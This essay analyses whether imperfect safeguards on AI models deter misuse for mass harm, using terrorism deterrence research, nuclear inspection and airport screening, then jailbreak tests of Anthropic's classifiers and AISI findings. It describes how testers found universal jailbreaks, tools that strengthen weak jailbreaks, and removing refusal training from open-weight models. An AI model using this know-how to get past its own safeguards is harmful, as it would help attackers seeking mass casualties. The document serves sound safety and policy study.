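Asking a model for help is usually an early step, so even a modest risk of exposure might put people off. But early steps also take little effort, and someone who takes one can still change their mind, so they may see a first request as a small experiment rather than a commitment to the whole plan. Asking a question is also seldom a crime, which limits the penalty anyone can threaten.

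### The people around the attacker

Davis and Jenkins divide a terrorist organisation into leaders, foot soldiers, financiers, recruiters, religious figures and people who arrange travel and supplies. Some are much easier to influence than others. For example, a wealthy man who sends money to al-Qaeda while living comfortably at home can lose his fortune, his freedom and his reputation.

Davis and Jenkins reject deterrence only as a complete strategy. Trager and Zagorcheva count their study among the sceptical ones because it calls deterrence "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. Davis and Jenkins want to use a wider range of influence, from winning people over to destroying a group as a warning to others. They also distinguish terrorists with practical political aims, who may stop once they achieve them, from those driven by the struggle itself, who will find new aims. They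 put al-Qaeda's leaders in the second group but many of its supporters in the first.

The study, which came from a six-month project that ended in 2002, offers a framework but does not test it. It cautions against expecting reliable predictions about whom a given measure will influence. It is more persuasive as a list of opportunities than as evidence that states have used them successfully.

A leader who lacks technical skill has to recruit people who have it, and any of them might refuse, lose their nerve or go to the police. If an AI model can do a technician's work, the leader needs fewer recruits, and safeguards have to provide the checks that the missing technician might have provided. Refusal training has to make the model decline requests the technician might have refused, and monitoring has to detect plans he might have reported. A leader using an open-weight model may face neither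 safeguard.

A group also depends on the approval of people outside it, and deterrence by delegitimisation tries to turn them against its violence. In 2005 al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq bombed hotels in Amman, killing about 60 people, most of them Muslims, and provoking outrage across Jordan. Two years later Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, whose writings had helped justify al-Qaeda's violence, publicly renounced much of it. Al-Qaeda's leaders made an effort to answer such criticism, so it evidently mattered to them.

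It is harder to show that the criticism prevented attacks. Payne, Scheber and colleagues (2012) find in *Deterrence and Al-Qa’ida* that the group's leaders noticed when violence lost them support, but tended to justify the violence afterwards with extreme interpretations of Islam. A lone attacker may have no supporters to lose. An AI model that argues with a user about his beliefs is also unlikely to have the authority of a former ally.

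### Do attackers avoid plans that may fail?

Denial may deter determined attackers where punishment does not, if they are willing to die but not to fail. Davis and Jenkins argue that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk, and that dying in a failed mission appeals to them much less than dying in a spectacular success. They cite earlier studies of terrorism by Jenkins and others, but give no count of abandoned plots.

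Payne and colleagues describe al-Qaeda's leaders as "conservative fanatics" who planned carefully, rehearsed important attacks and rejected some proposals as too complex and unlikely to succeed. A public failure would have damaged the organisation's standing. Payne and colleagues therefore expect defences that raise the risk of failure to help deter an attack.

They also reviewed ten conflicts between states and armed groups, from the Barbary pirates of the early 1800s to Hezbollah and the Chechen separatists. States rarely set out to deter these groups. Usually they tried to destroy a group, could not do it quickly, and found that it had changed its behaviour in ways that suggested deterrence. The change may also reflect defeat, which Sin warns against mistaking for deterrence. They think deterrence is most likely if the group has central leadership, an outside backer whom the state can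 pressure, a base within reach and enough patience to postpone its aims. A lone attacker has no leadership or backer to influence, so these cases are weak evidence about whether lone attackers can be deterred.

Strong security did not always deter al-Qaeda. Its members plotted to blow up transatlantic flights in 2006, and its Yemeni branch tried to destroy an airliner over Detroit in 2009 and cargo planes in 2010, even though aircraft were among the best-protected civilian targets in the world. One explanation is that even a failed attack on an aircraft benefits the attacker, because it frightens people and makes headlines. AI developers have an advantage here, since a blocked request to a model brings no such reward.

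Whether an imperfect defence deters also depends on how it fails. Davis and Jenkins distinguish defences with "open doors" from those that work unpredictably. A defence with an open door may not deter at all, because an attacker who knows where the gap is can plan to use it, but an unpredictable defence may deter strongly even if it often fails, because the attacker can't know whether it will fail for him. A filter that catches attacks at random is unpredictable in this sense until someone publishes a universal jailbreak, which is an open door.

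### When waiting counts as success

Attackers who want to avoid failure may wait for a better opportunity. In 2003 al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, called off a chemical attack planned for New York, reportedly because it was not impressive enough. If so, he had reason to cancel that attack but not to give up on a worse one later.

Payne and colleagues count any long postponement as successful deterrence. But Trager and Zagorcheva warn that "temporary deterrence" can make a state complacent while a group prepares something larger, although the delay is useful if the state uses it to pursue the group.

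Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the delay. Developers can make repairs and governments can prepare for an attack, but the attacker may be waiting for a more capable open-weight model. Anyone who counts postponed attacks as a benefit of AI safeguards should therefore say what will have improved by the time the attacker returns.

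### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was near. It was wealthy and had thousands of followers, including a number of science graduates. From 1990 it made several attempts to spread biological agents, none of which is known to have harmed anyone. Aum's leaders did not stop after these failures, which is evidence against the view that terrorists generally abandon methods that are likely to fail.

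They failed again, and meanwhile began work on chemical weapons. In June 1994 members released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people at the time. In March 1995 they did the same on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands.

Aum's failures seem to have discouraged the group so little because they had few consequences. The authorities didn't recognise the biological attacks as attacks, so nobody went to prison for them and the group suffered no public embarrassment. It could also absorb the wasted money and time. Al-Qaeda's leaders, by contrast, had reason to fear failures that would become known around the world.

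Aum Shinrikyo's case is a warning for AI developers. Their models' refusals are also private, and have little consequence for an attacker unless they could lead to a ban or a report to the police. For years, Aum faced almost no comparable risk.

When the police closed in, the threat of raids may have made matters worse. Aum's leaders expected the raids, and the subway attack was apparently an attempt to disrupt them. The threat of punishment might have deterred the group in 1990, but it came after the group already had a weapon.

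Payne and colleagues include Japan's conflict with Aum among their ten cases. Aum met two of the conditions they consider favourable to deterrence, because Asahara controlled it closely and the Japanese police could reach its main bases. But a leader who expects the final war within a few years has less reason to postpone an attack than one who plans over generations.

Aum's record also shows that obstacles can save lives without deterring anyone. Its biological programme failed for years because the work was difficult, but its leaders remained as willing to attack as ever. A single case can't establish how common such persistence is, because groups that never started left no attacks to study.

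### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Aum had far more money and skill than a typical lone attacker. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson ask whether biological risk comes mainly from the few actors as capable as Aum or from the many weaker ones.

In their model, an actor has to complete a series of steps to cause a biological event. More powerful actors are more likely to complete each step, but they are also much rarer, because power follows a power law like the one used earlier for attackers' patience. When there are many steps, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on who succeeds.

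A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance of completing any step, and ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance. If all of them try, the expected numbers of successes are as follows.

| Steps needed | Successes by weak actors | Successes by powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 270 | 7.3 |

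When misuse requires ten steps, powerful actors account for nearly all the danger. If a model's help effectively removed four of those steps, weak actors would succeed more than 100 times as often as before and become the larger threat. Powerful actors would gain much less, because they could already do most of the work.

Safeguards that restored those four steps would therefore prevent most of the added harm, even if they never stopped a state or a well-funded group. This supports Clymer and colleagues' decision to focus on novices, as long as the task is long and difficult without AI. It also suggests guarding the hardest steps most strictly, because a jailbreak that helps only with an easy step does little for someone who will fail at a harder one.

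The model describes who could succeed at misuse, but not how many people in each group would want to try. Powerful actors usually have more to lose.

### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if they stood to lose a great deal themselves. He argues that any large and varied population will include a few people willing to do almost anything. If a technology became destructive enough and easy enough to use, those few would make a catastrophe extremely likely unless society became much better at stopping them.

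Most of the influences described above don't work on such people. Davis and Jenkins, for example, suggest publicising that a contagious disease released in the United States would spread to the Middle East and kill huge numbers there. That might well deter someone fighting for his own people, but someone who wants everybody dead would take it as encouragement.

Denial may still affect what such a person does next. Trager and Zagorcheva think it can work to some extent against every type of terrorist, including those they consider otherwise undeterrable. Even a man who is certain to keep looking for a way to kill may drop a method he expects to fail. In Morral and Jackson's terms, safeguards could deter him tactically or operationally, but not strategically.

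The danger from people who can't be deterred depends on how many there are and what share of them are capable of causing mass death. Nobody knows either number, but suppose one person in a million would cause mass death whatever the consequences for themselves. In a world of eight billion, that is 8,000 people. If one in 10,000 of them had the necessary skill and resources, the expected number of capable people would be 0.8. If AI raised that share to one in 1,000, the expected number would be eight.

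Multiplying the fraction of people who want to cause destruction by the fraction able to cause it assumes that the wish and the ability are unrelated. People with one may be less likely to have the other, since long scientific training demands stability and gives people a career to protect. But someone with the wish can get the ability from others. Asahara relied on followers with science degrees, and a model could provide similar expertise to someone without such followers.

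If safeguards withheld the necessary help from nine in ten of the people whom AI would otherwise make capable, the expected number of capable attackers would fall from eight to about 1.5. It could not fall below 0.8, because that many would be capable without the model. The whole reduction would come from defeating attackers, even if all of them still wanted to attack.

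## Partial screening and displacement to easier targets

Customs officers, nuclear inspectors and airport screeners have tried for decades to deter people with partial checks. Their experience is relevant to premises 3 and 4 of the argument for imperfect safeguards, which are that enough adversaries give up and that those who do can't get the same help elsewhere.

### How many containers to open

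Fear that terrorists might ship a nuclear bomb to the United States in a freight container led to demands that officials inspect every container. In *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect*, Bier and Haphuriwat (2011) asked how many inspections would be enough to deter a smuggler. In *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011) used estimates from public data to study how inspection and a threat of retaliation work together.

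Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, restate and extend that calculation. In the simplest case, a smuggler hides one bomb in one container and can't tell which containers inspectors will open. If they open a share $x$ of all containers, and find a bomb in an opened container with probability $p$, they catch him with probability $xp$. He tries if

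$$(1-xp)(V-K_s) - xpK_f - C > 0.$$

Here $V$ is what a successful attack is worth to him and $C$ is the cost of acquiring and smuggling the bomb. $K_s$ is what retaliation would cost him after a success, and $K_f$ what it would cost him after a failure. The smallest share that deters him is therefore

$$x^* = \frac{1}{p}\left[1 - \frac{C+K_f}{V-K_s+K_f}\right].$$

Haphuriwat and colleagues' best estimate of $V$ is $3 trillion, because they count the damage to the United States as the attacker's gain. They put $C$ at $500 million to $1 billion, $K_s$ at $2.98 trillion, and $K_f$ at either zero or $50 billion. The table covers the case where $C$ is $1 billion and inspectors never miss a bomb in a container they open.

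| What the smuggler expects | Share of containers to inspect |
|---|---|
| No retaliation | 99.97% |
| Retaliation only if he fails | 98.3% |
| Retaliation only if he succeeds | 95% |
| Retaliation in both cases | 27% |

Without retaliation, the smuggler stands to gain 3,000 times what he spends, so a one-in-3,000 chance of success is enough to tempt him. Retaliation after a success reduces his net gain to $20 billion, but a one-in-20 chance is still enough. If failure also costs him $50 billion, he is deterred unless his chance of success is above 73%.

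Haphuriwat and colleagues conclude that partial inspection can deter in theory, but that without a threat of severe retaliation, inspectors will probably have to check every container. They consider a country's stance on retaliation at least as important as the percentage of containers it inspects.

The 27% figure is much less certain than that conclusion. The $20 billion gain is the difference between two huge guesses, and the researchers allow each to range from $500 billion to $10 trillion. If the smuggler thought retaliation would cost him $2.9 trillion instead of $2.98 trillion, his net gain would be $100 billion and inspectors would have to open 66% of containers. If he put the cost at $3 trillion, they would not have to open any. If inspectors find only half the bombs in the containers they open, the required share doubles from 27% to 54%, and in the other three cases even opening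 every container would not deter him.

The smuggler also has to believe the threat of retaliation. Shan and Zhuang add a stage to the game in which the government decides, after the attempt, whether to retaliate as it announced. It will do so only if the reputation it would preserve and the public approval it would gain together outweigh the harm it would suffer from retaliating. This condition is hard to meet after a foiled attempt, when nobody has died and retaliation might mean war with the country that supplied the bomb. If the smuggler expects the government to back down whether the attempt succeeds or fails, the share of inspections needed to deter him rises, often to 100%.

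Partial inspection saves little money compared with the damage an attack could cause. At an estimated $30 a container, checking all 12 million would cost $360 million and checking 27% would cost $98 million. If those are annual figures, full inspection would be worth the extra $262 million even if it prevented only one $3 trillion attack in 10,000 years. However, *Evaluating the Viability of 100 Per Cent Container Inspection at America's Ports* (2005) finds that full scanning is cost-effective only if attacks are quite likely or quite damaging, and that additional land and labour costs could make it infeasible.

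A person seeking an AI model's help with mass harm most resembles the smuggler who expects no retaliation. He loses almost nothing by asking, and he may be anonymous. An account ban is a penalty for failure, but judging by the table, such a penalty achieves little alone when the attacker values success enormously. The AI user can also rephrase his question and try again, whereas the smuggler gets only one attempt because inspectors who find his bomb keep it.

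AI developers have one advantage over customs officers because a classifier can examine every request at little cost. Their problem is the accuracy of each inspection, $p$, whereas ports mainly struggle to inspect a large enough share of cargo.

These calculations all value the smuggler's alternative at zero. If he had another way to attack that was worth $10 billion to him, inspecting 13% of containers instead of 27% would keep him away from the port. The containers would look better protected, but the bomb might arrive by another route. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) therefore calls for efforts against smuggling both within legitimate trade and outside it.

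### Checking nuclear material by sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not secretly using nuclear material for weapons. Its inspectors can't examine everything. Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the standard agreement with countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, sets two aims. Inspectors should detect in good time if a state diverts a significant quantity of material, roughly enough for one weapon, and should deter states from trying "by the risk of early detection".

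IAEA (1983), an agency booklet, explains how inspectors checked a random sample of the material at a site. They chose a sample size that gave a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The actual false alarm rate was much lower than 5% because inspectors followed up every anomaly before drawing a conclusion. The 90–95% figure applied only to accounting for material, and the agency had no satisfactory way to calculate how much its cameras and seals added to the chance of detection.

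Random sampling works well here because a state has to take a lot of material. Suppose a store holds 1,000 items and the state would have to replace 50 of them with dummies to get enough for a weapon. Inspectors who check 57 items at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one dummy. If a single item were enough for a weapon, 57 checks would find the dummy less than 6% of the time, and inspectors would have to check 950 items to reach 95%. A bomb in a container is like the single item, which is why the cargo calculation so often calls for near-total inspection.

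Misuse of AI can take many harmful conversations or only one. Suppose a developer's staff read a random 6% of a user's conversations and recognise anything harmful they see. They have about a 95% chance of reading at least one harmful conversation if the user needs 50, but only a 6% chance if he needs one. Partial review can therefore help a lot against long projects but very little against someone who needs a single answer.

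Detection deters a government only if it fears the consequences. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council and withdraw its assistance, but it can't compel a state to obey. The booklet concedes that formal international sanctions had not been very effective, citing those against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968. It gives more weight to how individual countries would react, but notes that they are reluctant to commit themselves in advance. The IAEA also can't know how much risk a government thinks it is taking.

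The IAEA did not expect inspections to end every weapons programme. According to the booklet, the risk of detection should be high enough that a state set on acquiring nuclear weapons would choose some other path over secret diversion. It might withdraw openly from the treaty on three months' notice, or build separate plants that inspectors don't visit. An open withdrawal would at least alert other countries and give them time to respond, whereas a blocked AI user who moves to a model on his own computer becomes harder to see.

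In 1983 the agency reported that it had not found a single case of diversion in twenty years. Its booklet described Iraq as abiding by its obligations. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, mostly at sites and with material it had never declared. Inspection may have helped push the programme away from declared plants, but the clean record at those plants was weak evidence of what Iraq was doing elsewhere.

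Another IAEA booklet plays down the agency's deterrent role, stating that deterrence matters in "very few cases, if any", since most governments accept inspection to reassure others. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds little evidence that the agency has ever prevented a diversion in time, and reports that it lacks the resources to meet its timing goals at every site. The 90–95% target describes what planners wanted from one kind of check, not how many governments the checks deterred.

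### Metal detectors and hijackers

Hijackings provide better evidence because there were many of them and universal passenger screening began on a known date. From January 1973, American airports screened all passengers with metal detectors or by hand. Hijackers had seized dozens of American aircraft in the previous five years, and attempts fell sharply after screening began.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) found that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but other forms of hostage-taking increased. Stronger security at American embassies coincided with more assassinations. In a review of research on deterring violent groups, START (2012), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites this work and two related studies as evidence that added security often shifts the target or tactic without reducing violence overall.

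The timing of the fall in hijackings doesn't prove that screening alone caused it. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or prosecute hijackers, which closed off a favourite destination. Hijacking therefore became both harder to carry out and more likely to be punished within a few weeks.

Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero (2005) tried to separate these effects in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*. They found fewer hijacking attempts after airports introduced metal detectors and posted police at checkpoints, and fewer attempts to divert aircraft to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. But when they divided hijackers by motive, they found that the measures reduced hijackings by people without terrorist aims and had no significant effect on hijackings by terrorists.

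Many non-terrorist hijackers wanted money or a way to reach Cuba, and could give up or find another way to get it. Terrorist hijackings were a minority, so a modest effect on them would have been hard to detect. Still, anyone who looked only at total hijackings would have overestimated how well the measures worked against terrorists, whom governments feared most.

Dugan and colleagues also found that hijackings tended to come soon after other hijackings, but only when the earlier ones had succeeded. Would-be hijackers apparently learned from the news whether the method worked. A published jailbreak may encourage misuse in the same way.

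### The checkpoints that missed 67 of 70

In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints at American airports. Screeners missed the items in 67 of 70 tests, or 96%.

These results don't mean that 96% of real attackers would have got through. The investigators presumably understood the system's weaknesses better than most terrorists do, and they risked nothing if a screener stopped them. A real attacker faces arrest if he is stopped, and he may give himself away by looking nervous. He also has to get a working device and evade the intelligence services before he reaches the checkpoint.

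Even so, between September 2001 and the tests no attacker had destroyed an American airliner. The screeners may have put attackers off because their reputation was much better than their performance. Or perhaps hardly anyone capable of such an attack was trying. Other layers may also have stopped attacks. In 2009, a man passed through an airport checkpoint abroad and tried to blow up a flight to Detroit, but passengers overpowered him.

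Nobody can tell from the quiet years alone which explanation is right, but al-Qaeda's repeated plots against aircraft show that security had not deterred everyone.

An AI developer whose filters missed 96% of dangerous requests could not rely on the filters' reputation to deter misuse for long, because users can test a filter without risk.

### What a quiet record proves

The value of a record without attacks depends on how many attacks there would otherwise have been. Suppose that without any safeguards people would attempt a mass-casualty attack once every five years on average. Even if the safeguards deterred nobody, the chance of no attempts in a given five-year period would be

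$$e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

Someone who at first thought the safeguards were equally likely to deter everybody or nobody should, after five years without an attempt, put the chance that they deter everybody at 73%. Those five years are some evidence of deterrence, but far from proof. If there were normally 20 attempts a year, as in the worst period for hijackings, the chance of even one year without an attempt would be about one in 500 million, so a sudden stop would mean that something had changed.

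The absence of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks so far is also weak evidence, because such attacks were rare before AI and the period has been short. Fraud and other frequent crimes could provide much better statistics, but they involve different people, and Dugan and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that terrorists respond in the same way.

Counting attempts as well as successes would give better evidence. If attacks stop because screeners catch everyone, attempts should continue until people learn that they fail, whereas if people are giving up beforehand, attempts should fall too. Investigators would also have to show that would-be attackers knew about the obstacle and had not gone elsewhere. Captured plans and interviews with prisoners can sometimes establish this, though prisoners may misremember their reasons or say what they think their questioners want to hear.

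Researchers can study deterrence and displacement more easily when authorities introduce a safeguard in some places before others. If half of all airports adopt metal detectors a year early, researchers can see whether attempts fall there first and whether they rise at the unprotected airports. If every airport adopts them at once, researchers can compare only before and after. An AI developer could run a similar test on minor misuse by randomly choosing which users get a warning about account bans, then comparing how many in each group try again. To learn whether the users who stopped had moved to a competitor, companies would have to share information about banned users, which raises privacy problems.

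Research on terrorism has seldom met these standards. In 2009, Morral and Jackson called deterrence poorly measured and poorly understood. In 2012, START found no studies that tested whether a government can deter a group by making it doubt that even successful attacks would achieve its ultimate goals.

### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

Displacement means that a blocked attacker moves to another target, tool, time or method. A burglar may try the next street when one gets better locks, or wait until the police patrol ends. The opposite effect is diffusion of benefits, in which a security measure also reduces crime beyond the places it protects. If thieves know that a town has installed cameras in some car parks but not which ones, they may avoid all of them.

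Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. Across 574 observations in which researchers had looked for displacement or diffusion of benefits, they found displacement in 26% and diffusion in 27%. In the smaller number of studies that allowed an overall comparison, less crime tended to move elsewhere than was prevented.

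This is strong evidence that blocking crime in one place doesn't merely move it somewhere else, but it applies only partly to determined attackers. Many burglars and car thieves act on opportunity and may not look for another target when one is blocked. Someone who has decided to kill large numbers of people has a stronger reason to keep looking. Evaluators also tend to measure crime on nearby streets over fairly short periods, so they can miss an offender who moves to another city, switches to fraud or comes back after a year.

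In a RAND working paper, *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts Deployed Against a Dynamic Terrorist Threat*, Jackson (2007) argues that violent groups facing a new defence change their behaviour to regain what they have lost. Anyone judging the defence therefore has to consider how the group will adapt. A test made in the week after a defence is introduced will usually overstate how well it works.

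Adapting still requires the group to learn a new method, which may work less well, and its members can make mistakes while learning. Displacement can therefore leave the public safer even if every attacker carries on. But it can also push attackers towards something worse, as Morral and Jackson's idea of risk transfer allows, so how much harm attackers can do after moving matters as well as how many move.

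Suppose 100 people want to carry out a large attack. With the best AI model and no safeguards, each would have a 10% chance of success, so ten attacks would succeed on average. Without any AI, each would have a 1% chance, and one would succeed. If safeguards kept all 100 people away from the best model and those people had no substitute, the safeguards would prevent nine attacks. If all 100 switched to a free but weaker model that gave each a 4% chance, four attacks would succeed and the safeguards would prevent six.

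In this example displacement is complete, yet two thirds of the benefit remains. That remainder depends entirely on the gap between the best model and the free one. If the free model improved enough to give each attacker an 8% chance, the safeguards would prevent only two attacks, and if it matched the best model, they would prevent none.

### The open-weight alternative

The most important substitute for a blocked user is an open-weight model, which raises $U$, the value of his best alternative, in the attacker's decision rule. Its refusals need not stop him for long, because he can remove them with further training. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that further training of an existing model costs relatively little, whereas training one from scratch costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

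Rescorla thinks safeguards are modestly effective on models that run on a company's own servers. But sophisticated users can switch to open models, so he considers it impractical to stop them from misusing AI and recommends focusing on the consequences of misuse. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, likewise sees "no practical way to stop a determined actor" from weaponising open models.

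Open models are only slightly weaker than the best closed ones. Rescorla compares them on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores from many tests. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, have historically trailed the leading closed models by about six months to a year. By some other measurements, the recent Chinese models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 are already competitive on certain tasks.

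The average lag between open and guarded models can be a poor guide to any particular danger. An open model might be a year behind in general but only a few months behind at finding software flaws, or it might lack specialised knowledge that matters for biology. A small difference in test scores could also matter a lot if a project has many steps and the weaker model makes an error at each one. For a given threat, the relevant lag is the time until an open model helps attackers about as much as the guarded model would have.

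Not every blocked user will switch to another model. The most capable open models need specialised hardware, which a novice has to buy or rent, and removing their refusal training takes some skill. A novice may also not know which model to choose, and a weaker model is more likely to give him wrong answers that he can't recognise. Impatient users may give up. But renting computing power is easy, and a skilled person can remove a model's refusal training and share the result, so later users need very little skill.

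One company's safeguards may also give some protection to other companies' systems, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Someone who gets refusals and a ban from one company may assume that all AI systems are equally well guarded and give up on using one. They can correct that mistake more easily than a burglar can correct a mistake about cameras, because they can try another model within minutes and at no risk.

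A developer's safeguards achieve little by the uplift measure if a comparable open model exists. But if several companies dropped their safeguards for this reason, each citing the others, attackers would have a wider choice of unguarded tools that are easier to use than a downloaded model. The argument also holds only for dangers on which the open model has caught up. A closed model that is six months ahead can do things that no open model can, and its safeguards have to protect those abilities.

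### What a few months are worth

If open models always catch up, safeguards on closed models only delay access to each dangerous ability. Sceptics conclude that the whole effort gains only months. Defenders of safeguards can accept this and reply that people need those months to repair weaknesses and prepare in other ways.

Which side is right depends largely on how long defenders take to prepare. Suppose they start as soon as a closed model acquires some dangerous ability, and its safeguards hold until an open model acquires the same ability nine months later (the middle of Rescorla's range). The table shows how long attackers would have the ability before defenders were ready.

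| Time defenders need | Exposure without safeguards | Exposure with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | None | 100% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 3 months | 75% |
| 5 years | 60 months | 51 months | 15% |

Cyberattacks are often closer to the top of the table. A software company can usually fix a flaw within weeks or months of learning about it, although many customers will be slow to install the fix and some old equipment can't be updated. Biological threats are mostly closer to the bottom, because developing vaccines and changing public health systems can take years. A nine-month delay does little against these threats unless defenders began work long before the ability appeared.

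The delay helps only if defenders use it. They have to know that a closed model has a new ability, so the developer has to tell them early, preferably before release. If they first learn of the danger when an open model causes harm, they will have missed the chance to prepare. The delay also helps little against a patient attacker if the weakness they plan to exploit will still be there in a year.

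The delay applies again to each new generation of models, so the sceptics' phrase "only months" can also mislead. As long as the delay stays at nine months, attackers who depend on open models never have the newest nine months of progress. How much harm this prevents depends on how fast abilities improve. If nine months of progress turns a model that gives a novice slight help into one that can guide him through a whole project, the delay provides substantial protection for as long as it lasts.

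But some dangers have a threshold. If a freely available model becomes good enough to help novices cause mass death, and society hasn't prepared, safeguards on newer models can't remove that help, only withhold any further help those models would add. Even if attackers always lag the best models by the same amount, they can still cross that threshold as the models improve.

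## What tests and incidents show about AI safeguards

Safeguards on the newest closed models can only block access to abilities that open models lack. Since 2025, developers, government testers and attackers have all tried to get past those safeguards. Most of the published evidence concerns Anthropic.

### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the attacker the company had in mind as someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who wants help making and using a weapon of mass destruction. Experts told Anthropic that such projects take a lot of knowledge and skill and often fail at one or more difficult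 steps.

Anthropic expects a non-expert attempting misuse to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A universal jailbreak that leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed would help such a person most, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) calls this kind of jailbreak "highly effective". The company concedes that someone might instead get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It thought this less likely and left it out of its main analysis, so its evidence mostly concerns long projects.

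Anthropic's policy required safeguards that are robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, because it saw no way to base a numerical estimate of the risk on real statistics. Unlike the imaginary developer that Clymer and colleagues describe, it set no numerical threshold for expected harm.

### How long testers needed

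The main new layer was a pair of classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them using a written list of permitted and forbidden uses. In the first large trial, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

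Despite that result of no success in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one success per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. A hundred people who each spent ten hours a month would together spend 1,000 hours every month.

In a public challenge that followed, testers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and only four answered all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Even after seven answers, the last one took at least three more hours, so a "universal" jailbreak still needed adjusting for each new question.

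Fifty hours is little more than a working week. If attackers' patience followed the exponential distribution used earlier, with a mean of ten weeks, that much extra work would make only about 12% of them give up. It is more impressive that 335 of the 339 never finished. The classifiers seem to have stopped mainly people who lacked the skill to beat them, and a novice can get round them by using a jailbreak that a skilled person has found.

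The testers had an advantage over a novice working alone, who may not recognise a wrong answer, because they received feedback on whether their answers were correct, including at least 40 rounds on one question. But they also faced larger classifiers than the ones Anthropic later deployed, and the company wanted the later ones to block fewer harmless requests, so the public version may have been easier to beat.

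Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make a model less useful. Graders gave the jailbroken answers an average of 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for an unguarded model. But Anthropic acknowledges that testers moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so much of the gap may reflect when they stopped trying. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded ones. A separate internal study of one jailbreak gives Anthropic's argument some further support.

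Later versions held up well against human testers. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had found narrow jailbreaks but no universal ones after 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Hayum cites this result in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one leading model as in another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is a large improvement, but a state or a well-funded group could easily spare several hours of an expert's time.

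The newest models are still vulnerable. CNAS reports that in April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. With Anthropic's Fable 5, AISI needed hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to long, multi-step tasks. In Gray Swan's comparison, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon gave help with chemical weapons about four times as often per attempt as GPT-6 Astra. That figure can't be converted into hours of expert work, because an expert learns from each failure.

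AISI's testers also have help that attackers lack. Anthropic gave them and their American counterparts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) unprotected models, design documents and real-time classifier scores, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). With this access, the testers found weaknesses before and after release, and one discovery led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of patching them. The testers also built software that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. If attackers get similar software, the hours a human expert needs to find a jailbreak will become a poor measure of protection.

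All these tests measure how well safeguards block attempts at misuse. The testers had permission, were often paid, and didn't risk a police investigation, so their persistence doesn't show how many real attackers the safeguards would have deterred.

### The record up to February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the safeguards had performed in public use. The company had raised its top reward for a new universal jailbreak from $26,000 to $45,000. On average, more than 100 people a month were trying to earn it, using accounts that Anthropic supplied and eight forbidden biology questions. Someone who earned the top reward after 50 hours of work would make $900 an hour.

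A reward can also prevent misuse by making people who have already found a jailbreak more inclined to report it than to publish or sell it. This should work on curious people and profit-seekers, whose discoveries novices might otherwise use, but it is unlikely to tempt someone who wants the weapon itself.

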